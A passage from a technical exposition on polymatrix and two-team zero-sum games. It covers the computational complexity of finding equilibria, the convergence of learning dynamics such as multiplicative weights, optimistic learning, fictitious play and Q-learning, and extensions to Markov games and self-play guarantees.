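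The method works only when the adversaries are independent. If we restore the edge between C and D, the inner maximisation contains products of their probabilities, so it is no longer a linear program. Minimising against team Y's best joint reply would also miss some equilibria, such as the one in which all four players play 0 even though C and D would gain by switching together.

To prove hardness, Hollender and colleagues replace each squared variable with a product of two copies, as above, but here an adversary can keep the copies nearly equal by punishing any difference. The result holds for two actions per player when ε is exponentially small. For larger ε, they give an algorithm based on gradient descent whose running time is a polynomial in the size of the game, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. An error of 0.01 is therefore feasible, but each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies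 the time bound by 100.

Finding an equilibrium is hard even with a single adversary if the players have many actions. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that the problem is CLS-complete for polymatrix games with two teammates against one adversary. If neither team has internal edges, however, every edge is zero-sum. The linear program then finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) note in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*.

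### Edges inside both teams

In June 2026, two groups independently proved that the general two-team problem is PPAD-complete. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is hard even if each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. That paper and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) both show that it is also hard with two players on each team, each with many actions. These results hold when ε shrinks like one over a polynomial in the size of the game, a much coarser precision than in the CLS results.

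Bernasconi and colleagues work with a min-max problem $\min_x \max_y f(x,y)$ in which all variables lie between 0 and 1. They look for a stationary point, where $x$ is a KKT point of the minimisation with $y$ fixed, and $y$ is a KKT point of the maximisation with $x$ fixed. The proof has four main steps:

1. Build a polynomial of degree 3 from a Pure-Circuit instance and a second PPAD-hard problem. At any stationary point, either all the gates work correctly or a faulty signal reveals a solution to the second problem.
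2. Replace the terms of degree 3 with quadratic ones.
3. Replace each variable with a chain of copies, one for each place where it appears, and add an opposing variable between neighbouring copies to keep them nearly equal.
4. Turn each variable into a player with two actions. The minimising variables form one team and the maximising variables form the other.

A copy has at most two neighbours that keep it in line and one other neighbour, which explains the limit of three.

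Step 2 cannot preserve exact solutions. A quadratic problem always has a stationary point in fractions, but a problem of degree 3 may have only irrational ones. The proof therefore only imitates the slope of each cubic term. To replace $\theta^3$, whose slope is $3\theta^2$, it adds maximising variables $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ and the quadratic expression

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{6i}{m^2}\Big(\theta - \frac{i}{m}\Big) z_i.$$

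Each $z_i$ is close to 1 if $\theta$ is clearly above $i/m$ and close to 0 if $\theta$ is clearly below it. With $m = 10$ and $\theta = 0.75$, the first seven variables are about 1, so the expression's slope with respect to $\theta$ is about $6 \times 28/100 = 1.68$, while the true slope is 1.6875. The match is not always this close, but the largest error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

In the case of two players against two, Bernasconi and colleagues use the fact that each player in their game has at most one neighbour on the same team. Each team therefore splits into two groups with no edges inside them, and one representative can play for each group, as in the reductions to two-player games.

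### Consequences for min-max optimisation

Min-max problems also arise in machine learning, for example in training generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The table shows what the results for two-team games imply for the corresponding min-max problems.

| Teams with internal edges | Form of $f(x,y)$ | Finding a stationary point | Precision at which it is hard |
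|---|---|---|---|
| None | Linear in $x$ and in $y$ | Polynomial time | – |
| X only | Products of $x$-variables, linear in $y$ | CLS-complete | Exponentially small ε |
| X and Y | Products within both groups | PPAD-complete | Polynomially small ε |

For problems that are linear on both sides, some algorithms reduce the error by a constant factor at each step, so the time needed grows only with the number of correct digits. When the problem includes products of $x$-variables, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of digits unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time. There is still an algorithm whose time grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

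With products on both sides, no algorithm can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate solution even in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds an approximate KKT point of a smooth function in that time. Earlier hardness proofs for min-max problems with separate constraints on $x$ and $y$ used complicated functions, which left open whether simpler functions were easier. The 2026 results show that the problem is hard even for quadratic polynomials, the lowest degree at which it could be hard. The complexity of two-team games with a constant $\varepsilon$, such as 0.01, is still open.

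## What happens when the players learn by repeated play?

Players who cannot compute an equilibrium may still find one by playing the same game many times and adjusting their mixed strategies after each round. In zero-sum polymatrix games, many simple learning rules bring the players' average strategies to equilibrium. But their strategies from round to round may circle the equilibrium forever or drift away from it.

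### One matrix gives every payoff

The large matrix $R$ from the first section turns the players' strategies $x$ into a list $Rx$ of what every action earns. Because this list is linear in $x$, payoffs against average play equal average payoffs. If $\bar x$ is the average of the strategies $x^1, \ldots, x^T$ from $T$ rounds, then

$$R\bar x = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T R x^t.$$

If every edge is zero-sum, then also $R^{\mathsf T} = -R$. Such matrices generate rotations, which explains the circling. We can assume $R^{\mathsf T} = -R$ for any zero-sum polymatrix game, because rewriting the edges and subtracting constants makes every edge zero-sum without changing incentives.

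### Learning without regret

Suppose that after each round, players find out what each of their actions would have earned. This is known as full feedback or gradient feedback. They need not know the payoff tables, the network or what anyone else did. If $u_i^t(s)$ is what action $s$ would have earned player $i$ in round $t$, the player's average regret is

$$\frac1T\Big[\max_s \sum_{t=1}^T u_i^t(s) - \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_s x_i^t(s)\,u_i^t(s)\Big].$$

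In repeated play, a player's average regret compares their payoffs with those the best fixed action would have given over the same rounds, whereas regret in earlier sections concerned a single profile. A learning rule is "no-regret" if the average regret has a limit of at most zero, whatever the other players do.

The multiplicative weights rule is a standard example. It raises the probability of actions that have just done well:

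$$x_i^{t+1}(s) = \frac{x_i^t(s)\, e^{\eta u_i^t(s)}}{\sum_{r} x_i^t(r)\, e^{\eta u_i^t(r)}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. With $\eta = 0.1$, a player who mixes equally between two actions that would have earned 1 and −1 raises the better action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.55.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. Each rule chooses the strategy that maximises the total payoff so far minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. A different penalty gives a form of gradient ascent, which adds a multiple of the payoffs to the probabilities and then corrects them so that they remain valid.

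If a player has $m$ actions and payoffs span a range of at most 1, multiplicative weights with a suitable $\eta$ has an average regret of at most $2\sqrt{\ln m / T}$ after $T$ rounds. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.017.

### Why average play approaches equilibrium

If the players draw one of the $T$ rounds at random and all use their strategies from that round, they follow a correlated plan, because the same draw applies to everyone. If each player's average regret is at most ε, nobody could gain more than ε by committing to a fixed action instead, so the plan is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. Player $i$'s marginal probabilities under the plan are the average strategy $\bar x_i$. The approximate version of the theorem on correlated plans then implies that, in a zero-sum polymatrix game with $n$ players, the average strategies form an $n\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

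Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, give an exact equation that explains the factor $n$:

$$\sum_i \Big[\max_s p_i(s, \bar x_{-i}) - p_i(\bar x)\Big] = \sum_i \text{(average regret of player } i).$$

By linearity, an action's payoff against $\bar x$ is the average of what it would have earned over the rounds. The players' payoffs sum to zero in every round and at $\bar x$, so the sum of each player's largest possible gain from deviating alone from $\bar x$ equals the sum of their average regrets. If every average regret is $\varepsilon$, this sum is $n\varepsilon$, so no player can gain more than $n\varepsilon$ by deviating, and $\bar x$ is an $n\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. With ten players and two actions each, the bound for multiplicative weights guarantees a 0.1-Nash equilibrium after about 28,000 rounds.

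Cai and Daskalakis (2011) proved that no-regret learning converges in this sense, and Cai and colleagues point out that it gives the players a decentralised way to find an equilibrium. In other polymatrix games, the correlated plan is still an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, but the average strategies may be far from any Nash equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibrium is also a weak requirement: *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites an example in which players use only actions that are always worse than some alternative.

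### Current play can go round in circles

In the triangle of matching-pennies games from the section on zero-sum games, A wants to match B, B wants to match C, and C wants to match A, while the other player in each pair wants to differ. A player's lean is their probability of playing heads minus their probability of playing tails. The leans of A, B and C are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the equilibria are the profiles in which all three are equal.

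Suppose the players learn continuously by gradient ascent, so that each lean changes in proportion to the advantage of heads over tails, which for A is $2(\beta - \gamma)$. With a suitable unit of time,

$$\dot\alpha = \beta - \gamma, \qquad \dot\beta = \gamma - \alpha, \qquad \dot\gamma = \alpha - \beta.$$

The sum $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ never changes, and neither does $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 + \gamma^2$. The leans therefore move in a circle around the line of equilibria. If A starts with a lean of 0.6 and the others mix equally, one full cycle looks like this:

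| Part of the cycle completed | Lean of A | Lean of B | Lean of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1/2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5/6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Each player's lean averages 0.2 over the cycle, and every player leaning 0.2 is an equilibrium. The players' current leans stay a constant distance of about 0.49 from that equilibrium, and their regrets always total at least 1.2.

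Learning in separate rounds moves the players away from the equilibria, because each step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance from the line of equilibria grows by 3% per round. After 48 rounds, one player plays heads every time.

### Conserved quantities and recurrence

The circling follows from a short calculation. Suppose a zero-sum polymatrix game has an interior equilibrium $x^*$, meaning one in which every player uses every action. All of a player's actions then earn the same against $x^*$, and these amounts add up to zero over the players. So $x^{\mathsf T} R x^* = 0$ for every profile $x$. Since $R^{\mathsf T} = -R$, we also have $x^{*\mathsf T} R x = 0$ and $x^{\mathsf T} R x = 0$, and therefore

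$$(x - x^*)^{\mathsf T} R x = 0.$$

Gradient ascent moves the players in the direction $Rx$, which is perpendicular to the line from $x^*$ to $x$, so they move around the equilibrium without getting closer. Other rules in the family conserve a different measure of distance. For example, continuous-time multiplicative weights keeps $(1-\alpha^2)(1-\beta^2)(1-\gamma^2)$ constant in the triangle.

With more players and actions, the path may not close exactly. But Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum polymatrix game with an interior equilibrium, continuous-time learning from this family is recurrent. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof has two parts:

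1. For each player, record how far the total payoff of each action is ahead of that of a reference action. A small cloud of starting points in the space of these differences can change shape but keeps its volume, because a player's own strategy doesn't affect what their actions earn.
2. The conserved distance keeps the cloud within a bounded region.

A cloud that moves within a bounded region and keeps its volume must eventually overlap places it has already been. Poincaré used this argument in 1890 to study the motion of planets.

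In continuous time, a player's average regret falls in proportion to one over the elapsed time, even while the strategies cycle.

The theorem depends on the interior equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game without one, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses. They converge to a single profile only if the game has a unique, pure equilibrium. Otherwise they cycle among the remaining actions. Mertikopoulos and colleagues leave the corresponding question for larger networks open.

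Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, connect these results to mechanics. A Hamiltonian system has positions and momenta whose motion follows from a single energy function, and that energy stays constant. When two players learn matching pennies by gradient ascent, their strategies move like a mass on a spring. One player's strategy acts as the position, the other's as the momentum, and the squared distance to equilibrium as the energy. For larger games, they use each player's accumulated strategy as the position and accumulated payoffs as the momentum. This also explains why play drifts outward when the players update in separate rounds, since a step along the tangent to a convex energy surface can never lower the energy.

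Ota and Fujimoto (2025), in *The Hamiltonian of Poly-matrix Zero-sum Games*, object that this approach recovers known conserved quantities but doesn't provide a genuine Hamiltonian for networks. Bailey and Piliouras note that their energy function for general networks counts the energy twice. Ota and Fujimoto's function uses current strategies and accumulated payoffs instead. Its value during play is the players' total payoff, which is always zero, and the conserved distance to equilibrium follows from a symmetry of the function. Both versions describe the same paths, so the disagreement is about the formalism.

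### Giving the latest payoff extra weight

The circling matters if we care about what the players do in each round. Averaging strategies is also impossible in some applications, such as certain problems in machine learning. Optimistic learning rules avoid the circling by counting the latest payoff twice, as a forecast of the next one. In optimistic multiplicative weights, the probability of action $s$ in round $t+1$ is proportional to

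$$\exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{t} u_i^k(s) + u_i^t(s)\Big]\Big).$$

For gradient ascent, the optimistic version is

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \eta R x^t + \eta R(x^t - x^{t-1}).$$

The last term, the correction, is roughly $\eta^2 R^2 x^t$, because the most recent move, $x^t - x^{t-1}$, is roughly $\eta R x^t$. In the triangle, $R$ turns any deviation from the line of equilibria by 90 degrees and lengthens it by a factor of $\sqrt3$. Applying $R$ twice turns the deviation by 180 degrees, so the correction points back towards equilibrium.

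With $\eta = 0.1$, the correction removes about 3% of the distance in each round, while the ordinary step adds about 1.5%, so the distance halves about every 44 rounds. The sum of the leans still doesn't change, so players who start with leans of 0.6, 0 and 0 converge to the equilibrium where all three leans are 0.2.

Ota and Fujimoto add a similar correction in continuous time, where it acts like friction. They prove convergence when the equilibrium is interior. For small corrections, their rule agrees with the continuous versions of optimistic learning and of the extragradient method, which takes a trial step before each actual step.

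Optimistic learning can still be very slow, even in a two-player game. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, analyse a zero-sum game in which the row player loses these amounts to the column player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | $\tfrac12 + \delta$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player uses row 2 with probability $\delta/(1+\delta)$, which is close to zero when $\delta$ is small. For any fixed $\delta$, optimistic multiplicative weights eventually converges exponentially fast, but the players first spend a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$ far from equilibrium. The error during these rounds doesn't shrink with $\delta$, so for any given number of rounds, there is a game in which the players are still far from equilibrium at the end. Therefore,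 no bound that depends only on the number of rounds and actions can guarantee that current play is close to equilibrium.

Averaging the errors over the first $T$ rounds doesn't help much, since in the worst case this average falls no faster than $1/\log T$. The error in the best round is smaller. For two-action games with an interior equilibrium, it is at most of order $T^{-1/6}$, though $T^{-1/6}$ is still 0.1 after a million rounds.

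### Faster convergence of current play

Cai, Luo and colleagues get around this problem by making the players use their average strategies. Each player runs a learning rule privately, which produces strategies $x_i^1, x_i^2, \ldots$, but in round $t$ plays the average of the first $t$ of them. The difficulty is that the private rule needs the payoffs against the others' private strategies, which nobody plays. Linearity makes it possible to recover them. If $\bar u_i^t$ lists the payoffs that player $i$ observes in round $t$, the missing payoffs are

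$$u_i^t = t\,\bar u_i^t - \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} u_i^k.$$

For example, if an action would have earned 0.4 in round 1 and 0.1 in round 2, its payoff against the others' second private strategies is $2 \times 0.1 - 0.4 = -0.2$. In any polymatrix game, current play under the new rule equals average play under the old one.

In a zero-sum polymatrix game, using optimistic multiplicative weights as the private rule guarantees that the profile in round $T$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

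$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum_i \ln m_i}{\eta T}, \qquad \eta \le \frac{1}{2(n-1)},$$

where $m_i$ is player $i$'s number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For ten players with two actions each, ε is at most about $125/T$, so about 1,250 rounds are enough for an error of 0.1. The players don't need to decide in advance how many rounds to play, because the bound holds in every round.

But every player must follow the method, because the recovered payoffs are correct only if the others also play their averages. To protect themselves, players can track their regret and switch to a standard no-regret rule if their regret grows faster than it should.

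The guarantee is weaker with bandit feedback, where players see only the payoff of the action they took. They have to repeat the same strategies many times to estimate what the other actions would earn. Phase $t$ lasts for a number of rounds proportional to $t^4$, and players choose an action uniformly at random with probability $1/t$ so that they try every action often enough. After $t$ phases, the error is about $1/t$ and the total number of rounds $T$ is proportional to $t^5$, so the error falls roughly as $T^{-1/5}$. Halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many under full feedback.

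In October 2026, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* gave a faster rate for a different class of games. A game is harmonic if we can give each action a positive weight so that, at every profile, the weighted gains and losses from all possible switches by single players add up to zero. In such games, under a mild condition that polymatrix games always satisfy, optimistic learning with full feedback reduces a measure of distance to equilibrium at the rate

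$$e^{-\gamma \eta^2 t},$$

where $\gamma$ is now a positive number that depends on the game. In the triangle it is about 3 if we measure the squared distance. This doesn't contradict the slow examples above, because $\gamma$ can be extremely small. The paper also shows that ordinary learning without optimism moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic polymatrix games.

Harmonic games and polymatrix games overlap, but neither class contains the other. A zero-sum polymatrix game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, because it satisfies $(x - x^*)^{\mathsf T} R x = 0$, which is equivalent to the definition of a harmonic game. More generally, a polymatrix game is harmonic exactly when it has an interior equilibrium and we can make it zero-sum by rescaling each player's payoffs and dropping terms that the player cannot affect. The chain of A, B and C from the section on zero-sum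 games is not harmonic, because C never plays tails in equilibrium. The three-player game in which a player loses the product of three numbers is harmonic but not polymatrix.

| Learning rule | Feedback | Games | Error of current play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplicative weights | Full | Zero-sum polymatrix | May grow |
| Averaging method | Full | Zero-sum polymatrix | Order $\log m / T$ |
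| Averaging method with estimates | Bandit | Zero-sum polymatrix | About $T^{-1/5}$ |
| Optimistic learning | Full | Harmonic | Exponentially small, at a rate that depends on the game |

### Fictitious play

In each round of fictitious play, players choose a best response to how often the others have used each action so far. In a polymatrix game, they only need to keep a separate count for each neighbour. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* simplifies this further for games in which it doesn't matter who takes which action, by having players count only how many others chose each action.

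Park and colleagues list zero-sum polymatrix games among the classes in which fictitious play converges to equilibrium. Ewerhart and Valkanova proved this in *Fictitious Play in Networks* (2020). The continuous version has a short proof. Let $x$ be the average strategies so far and $b$ the players' best responses to them. In round $t$, the average moves about $1/t$ of the way towards $b$, so if we measure time by $\sigma = \ln t$, the average follows $dx/d\sigma = b - x$. In a zero-sum game, the total regret at $x$ is $W = b^{\mathsf T} R x$, and

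$$\frac{dW}{d\sigma} = b^{\mathsf T} R (b - x) = 0 - W.$$

The first term is zero because $b$ is itself a profile, so its payoffs add up to zero. Total regret therefore falls in proportion to $1/t$ for any number of players and any network. If it is 1.2 after 10 rounds, it is about 0.12 after 100. With separate rounds, fictitious play still converges, but this exact rate no longer holds.

Fictitious play also converges when all edges are coordination edges, because such games have a potential. It can fail to converge in other polymatrix games, such as a three-player game that Jordan studied in 1993. Each player chooses between two actions. A wins 1 for matching B, B wins 1 for matching C, and C wins 1 for differing from A. Players who don't get the outcome they want lose 1. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2. But from almost any starting point,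 the continuous version settles into a cycle. Whenever one player has used both actions equally often, the shares of the two actions differ by about 0.62 for one of the other players and 0.38 for the other. The cycles get longer because each new round changes the averages less than the one before. By the end of a cycle, the total number of rounds is about 18 times what it was at the start.

### Q-learning and the shape of the network

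Smoothed Q-learning is a rule for players who keep exploring. Players keep a score for each action that gives recent payoffs more weight, and choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. In continuous time, the list $y$ of all players' scores follows

$$\dot y = Rx - \tau y,$$

where $\tau$ is the exploration rate. With $\tau = 0$ this is multiplicative weights. A positive $\tau$ makes old payoffs fade and keeps every action in use.

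A resting point $q$ of this process is called a quantal response equilibrium. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, players sometimes use inferior actions, but the regret of a player with $m$ actions is at most $\tau \ln m$. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* shows that a zero-sum polymatrix game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium for any positive exploration rates, and that Q-learning always converges to it.

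To see why, let $D(q \,\|\, x)$ be the relative entropy summed over players, a measure of distance that is zero only when $x = q$. If everyone has the same exploration rate,

$$\frac{d}{dt} D(q \,\|\, x) = -\tau\big[D(q \,\|\, x) + D(x \,\|\, q)\big].$$

The payoffs contribute only the term $(q-x)^{\mathsf T} R (q-x)$, which is zero because $R^{\mathsf T} = -R$, so the convergence comes entirely from exploration. The distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$ for any number of players and any network. Less exploration brings the resting point closer to a Nash equilibrium but slows convergence.

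In other polymatrix games, a small amount of exploration may not be enough. Consider Jordan's game with $n$ players in a ring, where each player wants to match the next and the last wants to differ from the first. Equal mixing is the only resting point. It is stable if $\tau$ is above $\cos(\pi/n)$ and unstable if $\tau$ is below it:

| Players in the ring | Exploration rate needed for stability |
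|---|---|
| 2 | any positive rate |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.9995 |

The two-player ring is ordinary matching pennies, which is zero-sum. Longer rings need a higher exploration rate, but never one above 1, because each player has only one influencer.

In any two-action game, Q-learning converges to a single resting point from every start if $\tau$ is larger than the total size of the influence weights $w_{ji}$ (from the second section) on each player. This is because a small change in the others' scores then always affects a player's score less than the fading of old payoffs does. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar condition for games with any number of actions. This condition depends on the pairwise payoffs and the network but not directly on the number of players.

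A second sufficient condition uses the largest factor by which the matrix of weights can stretch a vector. Suppose 101 players each win 1 from every neighbour they match and lose 1 to every neighbour they don't. An exploration rate above 2 is enough if the players form a ring, above 10 if they form a star, and above 100 if everyone is connected to everyone else.

These figures depend on the scale of the payoffs. If we rescale each player's total payoff to lie between 0 and 1, the weights on any one player add up to at most 1/2, so any rate above 1/2 guarantees convergence in every two-action polymatrix game. But at a rate of 1/2, players respond only weakly to incentives. Even when one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, they choose the worse action about 12% of the time.

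## Do the results survive in sequential games and in games that are only nearly pairwise?

In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the players' individual probabilities in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. Many real interactions differ from a polymatrix game, either because the players' actions change the situation they face next or because their payoffs only roughly add up over pairs. The main question in both cases is how far this theorem still holds.

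### Markov games

A Markov game has a set of states. In each round, the players see the current state $s$ and choose actions at the same time. Player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s, a)$, where $a$ lists everyone's actions, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Each player's payoff is the sum of their rewards over $H$ rounds, or over infinitely many rounds with a discount factor $\beta < 1$, which makes a reward $t$ rounds away worth $\beta^t$ times as much as an immediate one. A policy gives a player's mixed strategy in each state. It is stationary if it doesn't change from round to round.

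In any state, a player cares about the current reward plus the value of what comes next:

$$r_i(s, a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_i(s'),$$

where $V_i(s')$ is what player $i$ expects to earn from state $s'$ onwards. Even if every reward is pairwise, the second term need not be. Suppose a gate opens when B and C both push it, and A earns 1 in the next round if the gate is open. Each reward depends only on the state, so it is trivially pairwise. But A's total payoff is 1 if both push and 0 otherwise, which gives a cross-difference of 1. This is the joint-help game from the second section, spread over two rounds.

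The problem disappears if B alone operates the gate. It also disappears if each push raises the probability of an open gate by 1/2, because that probability is then the sum of a part from B and a part from C.

### Who may control the transitions

Two papers from 2023 give conditions of this kind. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) requires the rewards in each state to be pairwise and to sum to zero. It also requires each state to have a single controller, a player whose action alone determines the probabilities of the next state. Different states can have different controllers and different interaction graphs.

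Park and colleagues start from the formula above and ask when it is a sum over pairs for every possible choice of future values. With more than two players, this happens exactly when the rewards are pairwise and the transitions have the form

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{j \in C} w_j(s)\, P_j(s' \mid s, a_j),$$

where the weights $w_j(s)$ add up to 1. It is as if a lottery picked one controller from the set $C$ in each round, and that player's action alone then determined the probabilities of the next state. Every controller must share an edge with every other player, because the next state matters to everyone. These edges need not carry any rewards. If no player has an edge to everyone else, the players' actions cannot affect the transitions at all.

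Kalogiannis and Panageas's condition is the special case in which one player has all the weight in each state. One of Park and colleagues' examples, the "Markov fashion game", needs the more general form. Players choose light or dark clothes. Conformists want to match their neighbours and the current trend, while rebels want to differ from both. In each round, one randomly drawn influencer's choice moves the trend a step towards light or dark.

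### When correlated plans still give Nash equilibria

Both papers prove that the theorem on coarse correlated equilibria carries over. Suppose the players follow a joint plan that draws a new profile in each state, and player $i$ considers a fixed policy instead. Player $i$'s expected reward in a state depends only on the others' individual probabilities, because rewards are pairwise. The same holds for the probabilities of the next state, because only one player's action at a time affects it. Working backwards from the last round shows that player $i$'s policy earns the same whether the others follow the plan or randomise independently with the same probabilities. The players' total payoff is still zero, so the rest of the proof is the same as for a single round.

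Kalogiannis and Panageas use a nonlinear program because their constraints multiply unknown transition probabilities by unknown future payoffs, which rules out the linear programming duality that Cai and colleagues used. They show directly that the players' individual probabilities solve this program. If no player can gain more than ε by leaving the plan, these probabilities form an $n\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium over $H$ rounds. Park and colleagues' bound is $(n+1)H\varepsilon$, or $(n+1)\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$ with discounting. With ten players and 20 rounds, the bounds are $10\varepsilon$ and $220\varepsilon$. But Park and colleagues' equilibrium is more demanding, because no player may gain much by deviating from it, starting from any state in any round, even states that the players never reach.

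As a result, an existing algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria of general Markov games also finds approximate Nash equilibria of these games. Its running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and in the numbers of players, states, rounds and actions. The theorem does not cover plans that depend on the history of play, and some learning methods produce such plans.

### Two players who control a transition together

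Kalogiannis and Panageas also show that the theorem can fail if two players control the same transition. With all rewards multiplied by 20, their counterexample works like this:

- In each of two rounds, players 1 and 2 can take or wait. Taking earns 1.
- If both take in the first round, they each lose 10 in the second, whatever they do then.
- Player 3 makes no decisions and pays whatever the other two earn.

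Suppose the two players follow a plan in which a fair coin decides in each round which of them takes. Each expects to earn 1 in total. A player who always took in the first round would clash with the other player half of the time, at an average loss of 5. Waiting in the first round and taking in the second would earn 1, no more than following the plan. The plan is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium.

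If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins instead, they clash in the first round with probability 1/4. Each player's expected payoff is $0.5 - 2.5 + 0.375 = -1.625$, and each would do better by waiting in the first round and taking in the second. The players' individual probabilities are therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

Player 3's total payoff is not pairwise, even though the rewards in each state are. It depends on the combination of choices in the first round, with a cross-difference of 20.

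Kalogiannis and Panageas left open whether games with several controllers have an efficient algorithm. A short construction shows that an efficient algorithm for all such games is unlikely. It starts from any two-player game and lets the two players' actions together select the next state. In that state, they receive their payoffs from the original game, and player 3 receives the negative of their sum. The result is a zero-sum polymatrix Markov game with the same equilibria as the original game, so finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

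### Why stationary policies are hard to find

Park and colleagues prove that in Markov games with infinitely many rounds, finding even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, for some constant error and a discount factor of 1/2, if the network contains a triangle or a path of four players. These cases cover every connected network except stars. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, the problem is still PPAD-hard when we require only that players cannot gain much by deviating, measured from the start of the game.

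The proof starts from two-player games in which the players take turns and the payoffs need not add up to zero, where finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium was already known to be PPAD-hard. It adds a third player who makes no decisions. Suppose it is player 1's turn, and an action should earn 5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 can lose 1 to player 2 on their shared edge and gain 6 from player 3. This gives both players the right payoffs and keeps every edge zero-sum. If both players acted at once, player 3's payoff would generally not be pairwise. Player 3 needs an edge with each of the others, which makes the network a triangle.

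The difficulty comes from requiring the same policy in every round. If policies can change over time, we can cut the game off after many rounds and work backwards. In each state of the last round, we solve an ordinary zero-sum polymatrix game. The solutions give the values of the states, which become part of the payoffs one round earlier, and we repeat this back to the first round. With a discount factor of 1/2 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the tenth round is worth at most 0.002. The errors from the rounds add up, so solving ten rounds with an error of 0.001 each leaves a regret of at most about 0.012, measured from the first round.

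Park and colleagues use various learning rules to solve the game in each state. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ with a form of optimistic multiplicative weights that adds a small reward for randomising. They prove a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ for a rule that rewards randomising but has no optimistic correction.

Stars are easier because the player in the middle can treat all the neighbours as a single opponent. The middle player's equilibrium payoff is therefore unique, which gives each state a single value for that player. Each update of these values reduces any error by the discount factor. In other networks, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, and the updates may never converge.

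Fictitious play also converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium on a star if the player in the middle controls the transitions and play visits every state infinitely often. The players must update their estimates of future payoffs more slowly than their beliefs about one another's strategies.

### Measuring the distance from pairwise form

The cross-difference test shows whether a game is exactly polymatrix. To measure how far a game is from the zero-sum case, MacQueen and Wright look for the constant-sum polymatrix game that fits it best. A game is within distance δ of this class if some constant-sum polymatrix game has payoffs $\hat p_i$ with

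$$|p_i(s) - \hat p_i(s)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every profile } s.$$

A linear program finds the smallest such δ, but it needs constraints for every profile, so it is practical only for small games.

Cross-differences give a quick lower bound on a game's distance from the nearest polymatrix game. Each one combines four payoffs and is zero in any polymatrix game. Changing each payoff by at most δ changes a cross-difference by at most 4δ, so a game with a cross-difference of $c$ has a distance of at least $|c|/4$. The joint-help game has a distance of at least 1/4. The parity game has a cross-difference of 2, so its distance is at least 1/2. No polymatrix game fits A's payoffs in the parity game better than one that always gives A 1/2.

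### Guarantees for strategies learned by self-play

MacQueen and Wright use this distance to bound how much a program trained by self-play can lose against new opponents. A program that learns with a no-regret rule keeps only its own part of the coarse correlated equilibrium from training when it faces them. Its loss is how much less it could earn against them than if the other players also played their parts of the equilibrium.

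Their guarantee depends on δ and on a second quantity, γ. In the fitted polymatrix game, take any profile in which no player can gain more than $2n\delta$ overall. Then γ must be at least as large as the most that any player could gain on a single edge, ignoring all the others. With $n$ players, the program's loss against any new opponents is at most

$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

The first term bounds the loss in the fitted game. On each constant-sum edge, the program can lose only what the other player gains, which is at most γ, and there are at most $n-1$ such edges. The second term covers the error of the fit, once for the program's predicted payoff and once for its actual payoff.

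The bound needs γ as well as the distance δ. In the game from the section on zero-sum games where players 1 and 2 can attack player 0, δ is zero, but player 0 can still lose 2. An attacker would gain 1 on its edge with player 0 alone, so γ is 1 and the bound is $2 \times 1 + 0 = 2$, which equals player 0's possible loss.

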